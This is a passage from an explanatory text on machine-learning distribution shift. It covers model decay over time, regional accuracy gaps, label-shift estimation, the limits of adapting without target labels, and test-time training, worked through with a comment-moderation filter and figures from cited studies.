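Holzinger and Colletti summarise each matrix by the average of its diagonal, the average of the cells for later periods, and the difference between the two, which they call decay. On the portraits, the largest convolutional network, a type that detects small visual patterns wherever they occur in an image, fell from about 93% to 79%. The smallest multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, fell only from 69% to 62%. Encoders pretrained on other images, with only a new final layer trained on the portraits, lost 8 to 10 points. They conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period are also the first to go out of date.

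Their decay calculation exaggerates this pattern. Models with early cut-offs can be tested on more later years than models with late cut-offs. With 104 yearly cut-offs, the earlier half supplies three quarters of the cells for later years but only half of the diagonal. Models with early cut-offs also had very little training data, and those trained only on data from 1905 did about as well as guessing.

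Comparing the average of the diagonal with the average of the later cells can show decay even when models don't age. For example, suppose three models trained on increasing amounts of data score 60%, 80% and 90% on every year. The diagonal averages 77%. The later cells contain the first model's score twice and the second's once, so they average 67%, which gives a decay of 10 points. The effect is largest for networks that improve most with more data, and these tend to have the highest accuracy on the diagonal.

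Single rows of the matrix avoid this problem. The next table gives average accuracy on the portraits, in per cent, for two cut-off years.

| Type of model | Trained to 1944: on 1944 | On later years | Trained to 1978: on 1978 | On later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 97.0 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 87.1 |
| Residual (a deeper convolutional type) | 98.2 | 82.0 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 82.4 | 70.0 | 74.2 | 79.0 |
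| Vision transformer | 91.0 | 70.7 | 67.8 | 73.7 |
| Pretrained encoder | 88.6 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 70.6 |

With a cut-off of 1944, the pretrained encoders lost 21 points and the convolutional networks 17, the reverse of their order in the overall averages. With a cut-off of 1978, all five types did better on later years than on 1978, probably because portraits from the late 1970s were hard to classify, perhaps because men and women wore their hair more alike. With both cut-offs, the convolutional and residual networks remained the most accurate on later years, so a developer who chose a steadier but less accurate model would have had worse results.

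The Amazon reviews support Holzinger and Colletti's conclusion better. Error here means the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, averaged so that each star rating counts equally. Among models trained on data up to the first half of 2020, the error of recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, rose by 0.094 on later reviews, compared with 0.073 for simpler networks that ignore word order. The more accurate recurrent networks therefore lost more accuracy over time, but their error on later reviews was still lower, at 0.72 compared with 0.80.

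Performance on the preprints fell only slightly. It was measured as the probability that a paper in a category scores higher for that category than a paper outside it. For the networks trained on the abstracts, this probability started at 97% to 98% and fell by about three points. However, these networks all received their text through RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, so even a network with a cut-off of 2008 depended on a model trained on much later text. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that performance fell so little in the later years because RoBERTa's training text already included the vocabulary.

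The same thing can easily happen to the company. If it builds its filter on a language model released in 2025, testing on comments from 2024 is a poor guide to how the filter will perform on future comments, even if the labelled training data stop in 2021. The test comments have to be newer than everything the model learned from, including the text from its initial training.

### Accuracy by region

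An average over places can hide a loss, just as a random split can. Suppose 70% of the comments in the second country come from around the capital, where the filter classifies 88% correctly. Another 20% come from the south, where it classifies 82% correctly. The remaining 10% come from a region whose dialect none of the annotators spoke, and there it classifies only 64% correctly. Overall accuracy is 84%, even though the filter is wrong about more than a third of the comments from that last region. The company should report accuracy for each region separately and pay particular attention to the worst.

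The worst region often needs more labels than its share of comments would provide. A random sample of 1,000 comments would contain only about 100 in the dialect, giving a margin of error of about nine points. Labelling 400 dialect comments would halve that margin. Small samples can also make gaps appear where there are none. If the filter were 85% accurate in each of ten regions and the company tested 100 comments from each, the best and worst regions would differ by about 11 points on average by chance.

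Researchers sometimes leave out places where data are scarce. Fernández-Narro and colleagues compared types of Mexican health institution in a registry of COVID-19 cases. They first removed types with too few patients or with almost all results in one class, including the two types whose data differed most from the rest. They then trained models to predict test results at one type of institution and tested them at others. The exclusions make sense for training stable models, but they mean that the comparison can't show how a model would perform at the most unusual types of institution.

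Much of the evidence on regional gaps comes from photographs of household objects. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko et al., 2023) cites an early finding from *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019) that accuracy could differ by up to 20% between regions. Researchers had good reason to hope that this gap would shrink as models improved, because accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition since 2010, rose greatly over the following years.

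Richards and colleagues tested that hope with 98 vision models, from older networks to CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. They used two collections of photographs taken and labelled by people around the world. DollarStreet has 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions. For comparison, they used standard robustness tests, in which models must recognise objects in sketches, artistic renditions and unusual poses.

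For each test, the paper fitted a line relating a model's score to its ImageNet score. An extra point on ImageNet went with 1.44 extra points on the standard robustness tests, but only 0.53 on DollarStreet. The headline result is that progress on ImageNet brought up to 2.5 times as much improvement on standard tests as on geographical ones. A developer who relied on the standard tests would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the models had improved at recognising objects around the world.

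On DollarStreet, the accuracy gap between Europe, the highest-scoring region, and Africa, the lowest, more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17 points. Some of the increase was to be expected, since a model that recognised nothing would have no gap. The gap didn't widen in this way on GeoDE, where the best CLIP model had a gap of 6.5 points and progress on ImageNet didn't predict whether the gap would grow or shrink.

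Better models didn't remove the regional gap in any of the findings, but only the DollarStreet results suggest that they widened it. DollarStreet also covers households with very different incomes, so income may explain some of its gap between continents. A company that finds a low score in one region should check whether the comments there also differ in some other way, such as the age of the writers.

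### What differs between places

A regional gap can have several causes, and Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, offer a useful way to divide them. They collected photographs from the United States and Asia, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. One part of the dataset covers 205 types of scene, and another covers 600 types of object. Treating each image as a foreground f and a background b, with a class label y, they write its probability as

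P(b, f, y) = P(b|y) P(f|y) P(y)

The first factor is the *context*, the surroundings in which a class of object usually appears. The second is the object's *design*, and the third is the proportion of images in each class. The formula assumes that, within a class, an object's design doesn't depend on its background. This is a simplification, since a modern stove is more likely to stand in a modern kitchen.

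Any of the three factors can change between places. A model trained on American images mistook an Asian kitchen for an art studio because of its surroundings. It also mistook an oil lamp for a bouquet because the lamp's design was unfamiliar, even though it had focused on the right part of the image. Class proportions differ too, with baseball stadiums more common in the American images and railway stations and monasteries more common in the Asian ones. Animals look much the same in both places but live in different surroundings. Bottled water and ice cream change little in appearance or surroundings, and accuracy on food fell least.

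For the comment filter, context would be the topics under which people insult each other, and design would be the words they use.

Kalluri and colleagues trained one standard network on each region and tested each network on both. The results, in per cent, form a matrix like the one for years.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on US images | Tested on Asian images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | US | 56.4 | 36.3 |
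| Scenes | Asia | 21.0 | 49.6 |
| Objects | US | 56.4 | 37.0 |
| Objects | Asia | 40.4 | 60.4 |

The American models lost about 20 points on both tasks when tested on Asian images, but for different reasons. The Asian scenes were apparently harder, since even the model trained in Asia got only 49.6% of them right, 13 points more than the American model. The Asian object images were easier, yet the American model scored 23 points below the Asian one on them, so its loss of 19 points understates how poorly it transferred. For scenes, the true difference could also be larger than 13 points, because most of the Asian training images had labels taken from users' tags, which are less reliable than labels checked by hand.

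To find out how much class proportions contributed, Kalluri and colleagues selected 200 to 300 images for each class and dropped classes with fewer. The gap between the two regions fell from 20.1 to 12.9 points for scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. The scene gap narrowed mainly because accuracy on Asian images rose by six points. For objects, accuracy on Asian images rose by only 0.3 points, and the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy on American images fell. Balancing the classes also changed the amount of training data and the set of classes, so these results don't isolate the effect of label shift. But they suggest that correcting the class proportions would leave most of the geographical gap.

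The remaining gap comes from differences in how objects look and in their surroundings. An unfamiliar mailbox on an unfamiliar street is covariate shift as long as people in both places would call it a mailbox, and new images contain at least some information about that shift. Initial training on far more images helped but didn't close the gap. Kalluri and colleagues trained models on up to 3.6 billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned them on American scenes, but these models were still less accurate in Asia than models fine-tuned on Asian scenes.

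Some models may already have useful knowledge about other places but not apply it. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a stove". *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues, 2024) added the country where each DollarStreet photograph was taken, as in "a photo of a stove in Burundi". With one version of CLIP, this raised accuracy by as much as 5.4 points in Africa and 2.6 in Asia. The company can try this with a 2026 vision-language model, but it should measure that model's regional gaps afresh, because scores from CLIP, which dates from 2021, may be a poor guide to those of newer models.

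## Working out what has changed, and what unlabelled data cannot show

Once the company knows how much accuracy the filter has lost, it needs to find out why before it can choose a repair. It makes sense to start with the checks that need no new labels. The company can compare old and new comments and, with one further assumption, estimate how common abuse has become. To find out whether the same comments are now judged differently, it has to ask some people.

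### Comparing the comments

The company can train a *domain classifier* to tell 2021 comments from new ones, using equal numbers of each, and then test it on comments left out of training. An accuracy of about 50% means the classifier found no difference, and a clearly higher accuracy means the inputs have changed.

In the earlier example of covariate shift, where the filter registers only an old insult, a newer slang term or neither, the insult's share of comments fell from 19% to 4% and the slang's rose from 1% to 16%. The best possible domain classifier would label comments with the insult "2021" and comments with the slang "new", label the rest at random, and be right 57.5% of the time. If abuse had halved instead, its accuracy would be 52.5%. If the old insult had become friendly, its accuracy would be 50%, because the comments would be the same as before.

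A high score therefore doesn't distinguish covariate shift from label shift, and a score of 50% doesn't rule out concept shift. A high score also doesn't prove that the change matters, because local place names could make the two sets easy to tell apart without affecting the filter. The company should therefore check which words the classifier relies on. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, did this kind of check with census data. Their training set contained only people aged 25 or under, and age was the feature that best separated it from the general population.

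If the comments have dates, the company can also group them into monthly batches and compare those. The software library that Fernández-Narro and colleagues built measures the distance between every pair of batches, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It then plots each batch as a point, with similar batches close together. If there is a sudden jump between two months, the company can look for something that happened then.

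A simpler check is to compare the filter's outputs in the two periods. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) recommends this because a change in one number per comment is much easier to detect than a change in thousands of words. If the same filter flagged 24% of comments in 2021 and flags 17% now, the comments must have changed.

### Estimating how common abuse is

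The 17% isn't the share of comments that are abusive, because the filter makes mistakes. Suppose tests in 2021 showed that it flags 80% of abusive comments (its hit rate) and 10% of acceptable ones (its false-alarm rate). If p is the share of new comments that are abusive, then

0.80p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.17

This gives 0.70p = 0.07, so p is 10%. Out of 10,000 comments, the filter flags 800 of the 1,000 abusive ones and 900 of the 9,000 acceptable ones. More than half of the comments it now hides are acceptable, compared with a third in 2021, when 20% of comments were abusive.

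Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes. They put the rates into a *confusion matrix*, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class, and solve the equations by inverting the matrix. The method works even if the model is biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix has an inverse. With two classes, it has one whenever the hit rate differs from the false-alarm rate.

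A poor model still makes the estimate less precise. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify slight errors in it. If the filter's false-alarm rate were really 12%, the same 17% would mean that only 7% of comments are abusive. Suppose the company measured both rates on 1,000 comments from 2021, of which 200 were abusive, and then counted flags among 10,000 new comments. Its estimate of 10% would have a margin of error of about three points. Most of that error comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so collecting more unlabelled comments would hardly reduce it.

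Another family of methods looks for the class proportions that best explain the model's probabilities, instead of using its yes-or-no answers. These methods assume the probabilities are correct. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that such a method did worse than the confusion-matrix method when applied naively.

### Correcting a single prediction

With an estimate of how common abuse is, the company can correct individual predictions. Developers often train on equal numbers of examples from each class, even when one class is rare. Suppose the company did this, and the filter gives a comment a 0.60 probability of being abusive. Those are odds of 3 to 2, learned when the overall odds of abuse were 1 to 1. In the target, the overall odds are 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the new odds for this comment are

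3/2 × 1/9 = 1/6

which is a probability of 1/7, or 0.14. The filter would have hidden the comment but should now let it through. To justify hiding a comment, the original probability would have to be above 0.90.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2022) use the same adjustment in *Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets*. They trained models on scans from one hospital to identify the stage of a liver disease, then tested them at two others where the stages occurred in different proportions. Gradually changing the training proportions towards those of one test hospital improved performance there, which suggests that the difference in proportions caused part of the loss. Their method for label shift raised accuracy from 52.5% to 61.0% at one hospital and from 40.7% to 50.7% at the other. Tent, a general test-time adaptation method based on entropy minimisation, reached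 only 53.2% and 42.7%. The test hospitals contributed 99 and 50 patients, so the ten-point gain at the smaller one represents five patients.

The correction also assumes that 0.60 was right for the training data. This is doubtful if the labels came from majority votes, which hide disagreement. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested language models on sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people. Adjusting the models' probabilities to match single labels left them further from the actual split of opinion than adjusting them to match the votes. The models had at most 340 million parameters, but the problem starts with the labels, so it could affect larger models too.

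### How the estimate can fail

The calculation of 10% assumes that the filter's hit rate and false-alarm rate have not changed since 2021. This is true under label shift, where abusive and acceptable comments each look as they did before. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which presents a newer estimator, makes the same assumption.

Suppose instead that abuse is still at 20%, but the filter misses so much of the new slang that its hit rate has dropped to 50%. It now flags 18% of comments. The company calculates that 11% are abusive and wrongly concludes that abuse has almost halved.

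Concept shift has the opposite effect. If readers in the second country take the old insult as friendly, the comments are unchanged and the filter flags 24% of them, as it did in 2021. The calculation then estimates that 20% are abusive, although readers there consider only 10.5% abusive, and the company would see no reason to correct anything.

More data doesn't correct a mistaken assumption of label shift, which is when class proportions change but the distribution of points within each class doesn't. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) simulated five classes and used estimated class proportions to build sets of possible answers that should include the right class 90% of the time. The sets met this target under label shift. When the variance within each class increased by 20%, they fell short at every sample size, even with the true class proportions.

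### Why unlabelled comments can't reveal a new rule

No better estimator could get round the problem of concept shift without further information. The argument has three premises:

1. Two target populations can write identical comments and want different labels for them.
2. A method that receives only unlabelled comments from the target returns the same filter for both populations.
3. Wherever the two populations want different labels, that filter is wrong for one of them.

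Suppose countries A and B disagree about 20% of comments. The filter's error rates in the two countries must then add up to at least 20%, so at least one of those rates is 10% or more.

The first premise holds because the comments people write don't determine what offends them. The second holds because the method gets the same labelled data from 2021 and the same new comments in both countries. Even if it makes random choices, it has the same chance of producing any given filter in both. A larger model or a million more comments wouldn't change this. An error of 10% is the best case, in which the filter matches each country's labels on half of the disputed comments. If it matched A's labels on all of them, its error in B would be 20%.

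Adaptation may still work if the filter happens to suit the country it is in, but the company can't tell from unlabelled comments whether it does. Lipton and colleagues point out that, in general, developers can't correct a model without target labels unless they assume something about how the distribution changes.

A model could avoid some errors by returning several possible labels instead of one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study such models and require the set of labels to include the right one at a fixed rate for every class. They construct two populations with identical inputs, only one of which applies a certain label to a certain group of inputs. A method without target labels has to include that label for those inputs in both cases, which makes its answers needlessly vague for the population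 that doesn't apply it to them. For the comment filter, this would mean sending every comment with the old insult to a moderator, which is safe but leaves moderators to make decisions the filter was meant to make.

### Possible ways out

One response is to add an assumption that connects inputs to labels. If the company assumes that the labelling rule hasn't changed, it excludes populations like B. It could instead assume that the rule has changed for at most 4% of comments, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Han and colleagues accept that their result doesn't apply under such assumptions, because they rule out some of the populations that could otherwise have produced the data.

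Unlabelled comments can sometimes refute such an assumption. In 2021 the new slang appeared in 3% of abusive comments and 0.5% of acceptable ones. Under label shift, its share of all comments would stay between those figures, whatever the proportion of abusive comments. If it now appears in 16% of comments, label shift alone can't explain the change. But no such check can confirm that the labelling rule is unchanged, because A and B would give the same result.

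In real countries with different ideas of abuse, people's comments would probably differ somewhat too. People may answer a friendly insult with a joke and a hostile one with a complaint, and an adaptation method could use those replies as clues. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing what a joking reply means in the target country.

If the rule changes for at most 2% of comments a year, a filter that matched it perfectly in 2021 will disagree with it on at most 10% of comments in 2026. The company can use this limit to decide how long to wait before buying new labels. But the limit doesn't show which comments the filter should treat differently, since the rule could drift for five years in one population and stay the same in another while both wrote identical comments. Gradual change helps more when the inputs are changing. If new slang first appears alongside the old insult, the filter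 has a chance to learn the connection before the insult disappears.

User feedback can help because reports and appeals are a kind of label, but they are a biased sample. Of the 1,700 comments that the filter hides in every 10,000, 900 are acceptable. If the writers of 10% of the acceptable comments and 5% of the 800 abusive ones appeal, the moderators receive 130 appeals and find 90 of them (69%) justified, although only 53% of the hidden comments were acceptable. Appeals also provide no information about the abuse that the filter let through. The company can use feedback to detect a problem, but it needs a random sample to measure how large the problem is.

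### What a small labelled sample shows

Suppose the company picks 400 new comments at random, has people in the target country label them, and finds that the filter agrees with 80% of the labels. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.039

or about four points in either direction. Halving it would take 1,600 labels. The sample is less informative about rare classes. If 10% of comments are abusive, it contains only about 40 abusive ones, and a hit rate of 80% measured on 40 comments has a margin of about 12 points. Han and colleagues find a similar pattern for their prediction sets, where the number of labels needed grows in proportion to K log K / ε², with K the number of classes and ε the error allowed in each class's threshold.

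A specific suspicion takes fewer labels to test. If annotators in the target country label 30 random comments containing the old insult and call only three abusive, the 60% rate from 2021 clearly no longer applies there.

If the company has no particular word in mind, it needs a general test for a change in the labelling rule. A model trained on one country's data may do badly on the other's just because the inputs are unfamiliar, so training a model on each country and testing it on the other is not a reliable test. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, shows this with simulated data. As the two sets of inputs became more different, a score based on swapping models rose from 0.001 to 0.346, although the labelling rule was the same in both.

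Oda's alternative trains two domain classifiers on labelled data from both sides. One receives only the input, while the other also receives its label. If the rule hasn't changed, the label gives no extra help in telling where an input came from. Suppose the old insult is equally common in both countries, but 60% of its uses are abusive in the source and 10% in the target. An abusive comment containing it then has an 86% chance of coming from the source. Oda measures the change in the rule as

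D = CE(Z | X) − CE(Z | X, Y)

where Z is the dataset an example came from and CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error that penalises confident mistakes most. If both sides have the same inputs and never disagree internally about a label, D divided by ln 2 is the share of inputs they label differently. For countries A and B, it would be 0.2.

To imitate a change of guidelines, Oda swapped two easily confused classes in part of a dataset, affecting 22% of the examples. Comparisons of the inputs showed no change, while D detected the swap at nine standard errors. When Oda compared real annotators of images, fast with slow and more accurate with less accurate, any differences were too small for the method to detect. A value of D near zero is also inconclusive if the inputs are very different, because the first classifier can already distinguish the datasets and adding the label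 helps little.

### Dividing the loss among its causes

With labels from both sides, the company can also estimate how much each change has cost. Cai and colleagues begin from the fact that two labelling rules can only be compared on inputs that occur under both. They train a domain classifier, then weight each source example by its probability of coming from the target and each target example by its probability of coming from the source. This produces a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common on both sides. Let P be the source, Q the target, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) the model's expected error on input x under each labelling rule. The increase in error is then the sum of three differences:

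- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of moving from source inputs to shared inputs
- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], the effect of changing the labelling rule on shared inputs
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of moving from shared inputs to target inputs

This version has no term for class proportions. A change in those proportions affects both P(X) and P(Y|X), so some of the resulting drop in performance would look like a change of rule. Cai and colleagues suggest a separate analysis based on the labels. The company could also remove the effect first by weighting its 2021 test comments to match the target's class proportions.

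For example, suppose a version of the filter flags 74% of abusive comments and 6% of acceptable ones. In 2021, with 20% of comments abusive, it is 90% accurate. It is then used in a country where 30% of comments are abusive, and its accuracy falls to 78%. The invented figures below break down this 12-point loss.

| Comments tested | Labels from | Accuracy | Points lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
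| All 2021 comments | Source | 90% | | |
| The same, weighted to 30% abusive | Source | 88% | 2 | Class proportions |
| The same, also weighted towards shared comments | Source | 87% | 1 | Inputs |
| New comments, weighted towards shared comments | Target | 80% | 7 | Labelling rule |
| All new comments | Target | 78% | 2 | Inputs |

Changes in the inputs account for three of the 12 points, class proportions for two and the labelling rule for seven. An adaptation method that receives only new, unlabelled comments has some information about the first five points, but none that would reliably recover the other seven. This split is approximate, because taking the steps in a different order could change it. With 400 target labels, the final accuracy also has a margin of error of four points, which is larger than the effect of either the inputs or the class proportions. Reducing that margin to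 one point would take more than 6,000 labels.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) also divides the loss into effects of inputs and effects of outcomes, then searches for subgroups in which either effect is large. The seven-point loss might, for example, come almost entirely from one dialect.

When much of a model's loss in accuracy is attributed to a change in the labelling rule, the cause may be a missing input rather than a change in people's standards. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, without including their education. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, and they attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X). People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so the same recorded characteristics went with different chances of employment. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in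 Maryland to 70%. The comment filter might similarly need the comment that a writer was replying to as an input.

They also examined a method that uses unlabelled target data to make a model's internal features similar across source and target. On satellite images, it reduced the loss from differences in those features, but the loss from changes in how the features relate to labels grew. Overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary training.

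*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, by Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), reports a case in which the relation between inputs and labels seems to matter most. The researchers studied experiments that suppress genes in human cells. Nobody had directly measured how well the suppression worked, so their substitute label was the change in each RNA molecule's level between day 2 and day 7 in one type of cell. They call a change in the relation between inputs and such labels *supervision drift*.

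A simple linear model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the labels when training and test data came from the same cells on the same day. The correlation was still 0.40 when the model was trained on another type of cell, but only 0.01 when it was trained on day 2 and tested on day 7. The correlation between RNA levels and labels also went from −0.47 on day 2 to roughly zero on day 7. Standardising the inputs didn't help, and Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that supervision drift, rather than a simple change in inputs, caused the failure.

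Their evidence is suggestive at best. Predictions were worse where drift was larger, but there were only six pairs of conditions, and the correlations of −0.24 and −0.48 could easily be due to chance. They ruled out a change in inputs only indirectly. They also calculated the label by subtracting the day 2 level, which by itself creates some negative correlation with that level. When they recalculated the labels from separate RNA molecules, the model trained on the other type of cell also failed, with a correlation of −0.21.

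## Test-time training step by step

New unlabelled comments contain information about unfamiliar words, topics and styles, although they can't reveal a new labelling rule. Test-time training is one way to use that information. Sun and colleagues developed it for photographs, with rotation prediction as the self-supervised task.

### The algorithm

The network is shaped like a Y. Its stem is an *encoder*, a stack of layers that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Two *heads* branch from the encoder. The main head uses the features to classify the object in the image, and the self-supervised head uses the same features to classify the image's angle of rotation.

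Before deployment, developers train the whole network on labelled images, a stage called *joint training*. For every image, they calculate a *loss* for each task, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. They then adjust the encoder and both heads to reduce the sum of the two losses.

After deployment, an image arrives without a label, and a program takes these steps:

1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image, and rotate each copy by a multiple of 90 degrees.
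2. Have the network predict the angles, and calculate the rotation loss.
3. Calculate the *gradient* of that loss, which is the direction of change in the encoder's parameters that would increase the loss fastest. Move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat the first three steps a fixed number of times.
5. Classify the original image with the updated encoder and the unchanged main head.

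The hope is that both tasks need similar features. For example, to tell which way up a dog is in a noisy photograph, the encoder has to pick out the dog's head and legs despite the camera noise, and the main task needs those features too.

In the comment filter, the training task would be filling in hidden words instead of predicting rotation. The program would adjust the encoder on each comment before the main head classified the comment as abusive or not.

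### Resetting or keeping the updates

In the standard version, the program takes ten gradient steps for each image, makes its prediction, and then restores the original encoder. This prevents a bad update from affecting the next image, but it also discards any useful changes.

In the online version, the program updates the encoder by one step per image and keeps each update, so the encoder can adjust over time to whatever the images have in common. Sun and colleagues assume that the images come from one distribution, or from one that changes smoothly. A comment filter that switched back and forth between a forum for teenage gamers and one for retired teachers would break this assumption, and its updates from one forum could make it perform worse on the other.

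Both versions are slow. Sun and colleagues estimate that a prediction takes 2 × (copies per batch) × (number of steps) times as long as usual, or 640 times as long with 32 copies and ten steps. They suggest two ways to reduce this time, which they tested only briefly. One larger step worked almost as well as ten small ones. The program could also skip the training for images on which the rotation loss was already low, which was about 80% of them. The other 20% included most of the images that the network misclassified.

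### When a step on one task helps the other

Sun and colleagues also proved a condition under which the update helps. Write θ for the parameters, l_m for the main loss and l_s for the self-supervised loss. One step of size η changes θ to

θ′ = θ − η∇l_s

where ∇l_s is the gradient of the self-supervised loss. The condition concerns the *inner product* ⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two gradients. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, at an angle of less than 90 degrees.

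The theorem assumes that the main loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters change. It also assumes that neither gradient is longer than G. If the inner product is greater than a positive number ε, then a step of size η = ε/(βG²) reduces the main loss.

The reason is an inequality that holds for any smooth loss:

l_m(θ′) ≤ l_m(θ) − η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩ + ½βη²‖∇l_s‖²

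The middle term is the reduction in the main loss from moving in a helpful direction, and the last term is the most that the curvature of the loss can offset it. With the step size above, the reduction is more than ε²/(βG²) and the offset is at most ε²/(2βG²), so the main loss must fall. This inequality doesn't depend on convexity, which may be why a similar pattern appears in deep networks, whose losses aren't convex.

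Sun and colleagues looked for that pattern in 75 test sets of corrupted images, covering 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For each set, they compared the average inner product with the reduction in error from test-time training. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version.

The correlations are strong, but calculating the gradient of the main loss requires true labels. Sun and colleagues had labels for their test images, but a company with unlabelled comments couldn't check the theorem's condition. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* calls the theorem's explanation shallow because it replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, a task whose gradients happen to agree with those of the main task. All 75 sets contained altered copies of the same pictures with their original labels, so the correlations are evidence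 only about covariate shift.

### A worked example

Sun and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a network small enough to calculate by hand. The encoder multiplies an input x by a list of numbers A, and the heads are two more lists, v for the main task and w for the self-supervised one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main task is to rate how offensive a comment is, and that

A = (1, 1), v = (1, 0.5), w = (0.5, 1), x = 1

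The main prediction is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The self-supervised prediction is also 1.5, but the correct answer to that task, which the program can work out from the comment itself, is 1.9. The error is 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the update adds 0.5 × 0.4 × w to the encoder:

A′ = (1, 1) + 0.2 × (0.5, 1) = (1.1, 1.2)

The self-supervised loss is half the squared error, and its gradient is (−0.2, −0.4). After the update, the main prediction is 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.7. Whether this is an improvement depends on the true label.

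| True label | Gradient of the main loss | Inner product | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−0.5, −0.25) | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | −0.2 | 0.125 | 0.245 |

The update removes almost two thirds of the loss if people in the source country rate the comment 2, but nearly doubles the loss if people in the target country rate the same comment 1. The program doesn't use the label to calculate A′, so it would make this update in both countries.

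The step size also matters. If the true label were 1.55, the gradients would agree, but the step would overshoot and increase the loss. If the label were 2, a step size of 1.25 would reduce the loss to exactly zero, but calculating that step size requires knowing the label. Many small steps would not reduce the loss to zero, because the self-supervised error would reach zero when the self-supervised prediction reached 1.9, and the main prediction would then be only 1.82.

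### The first results

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small images) and ImageNet (a thousand classes). The corrupted versions add noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage. The table gives percentage error rates, averaged over the 15 corruptions at the highest severity. The last column is for CIFAR-10.1, which contains 2,000 new images that other researchers collected by following CIFAR-10's original procedure as closely as they could.

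| Method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 8.9 | 34.6 | 86.6 | 17.4 |
| Joint training, then fixed | 8.1 | 33.3 | 85.6 | 16.7 |
| Test-time training, standard | 7.9 | 31.0 | 83.6 | 15.9 |
| Test-time training, online | 8.2 | 20.4 | 66.3 | not reported |

Joint training is the right baseline because it already reduces the error without any updates in deployment. Compared with joint training alone, adapting to each image separately reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 2.3 points, and the online version, which keeps the updates from one image to the next, reduced it by 12.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from accumulating updates over the stream of images. These streams were unusually favourable, since all the images in each one had the same type of corruption at the same severity. On ImageNet,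 accuracy was often still rising after 50,000 images. In a harder test with gradually increasing noise, the online version still did better than the fixed network.

The online version also had lower error on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions than a method that received all the unlabelled test images in advance. Sun and colleagues explain that the other method has to find features that work for both the old images and the new ones, while the online version can forget the old ones. A filter that had to work in both countries at once would lose this advantage.

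Test-time training helped less on CIFAR-10.1. People find these images no harder than the originals, but the jointly trained network's error rose from 8.1% on the originals to 16.7%. Standard test-time training recovered 0.8 points, about a tenth of the increase. That is 16 of 2,000 images, so chance may have contributed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is small, but no earlier method had improved an existing model on this set.

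A test on video frames suggests why the choice of self-supervised task matters. Test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%, but accuracy on aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which made the rotation task too easy, because the network could detect a quarter turn from the margins without recognising anything. In other frames the aeroplane was surrounded by sky, and often even a person couldn't have told whether the picture was rotated. Accuracy on cars didn't change either, and this explanation fits cars less well.

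### When the encoder adapts too well

A network can also get better at the self-supervised task while getting worse at the main one. *TTT++* (Liu, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) showed this with points that form two interlocking crescents. The main task was to tell which crescent a point belonged to, and the self-supervised task was to tell which side of a dividing line it was on. The tasks were closely related, and a small network learned both almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues then moved and rotated all the points. When the shift was large, test-time training made the main predictions worse, because the self-supervised loss did not keep the features in a form that the main head could use.

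Their remedy is to store a summary of the training features, consisting of their averages (μ) and their covariances (Σ), which record how the features vary together. In deployment, they add a penalty to the self-supervised loss:

‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖²

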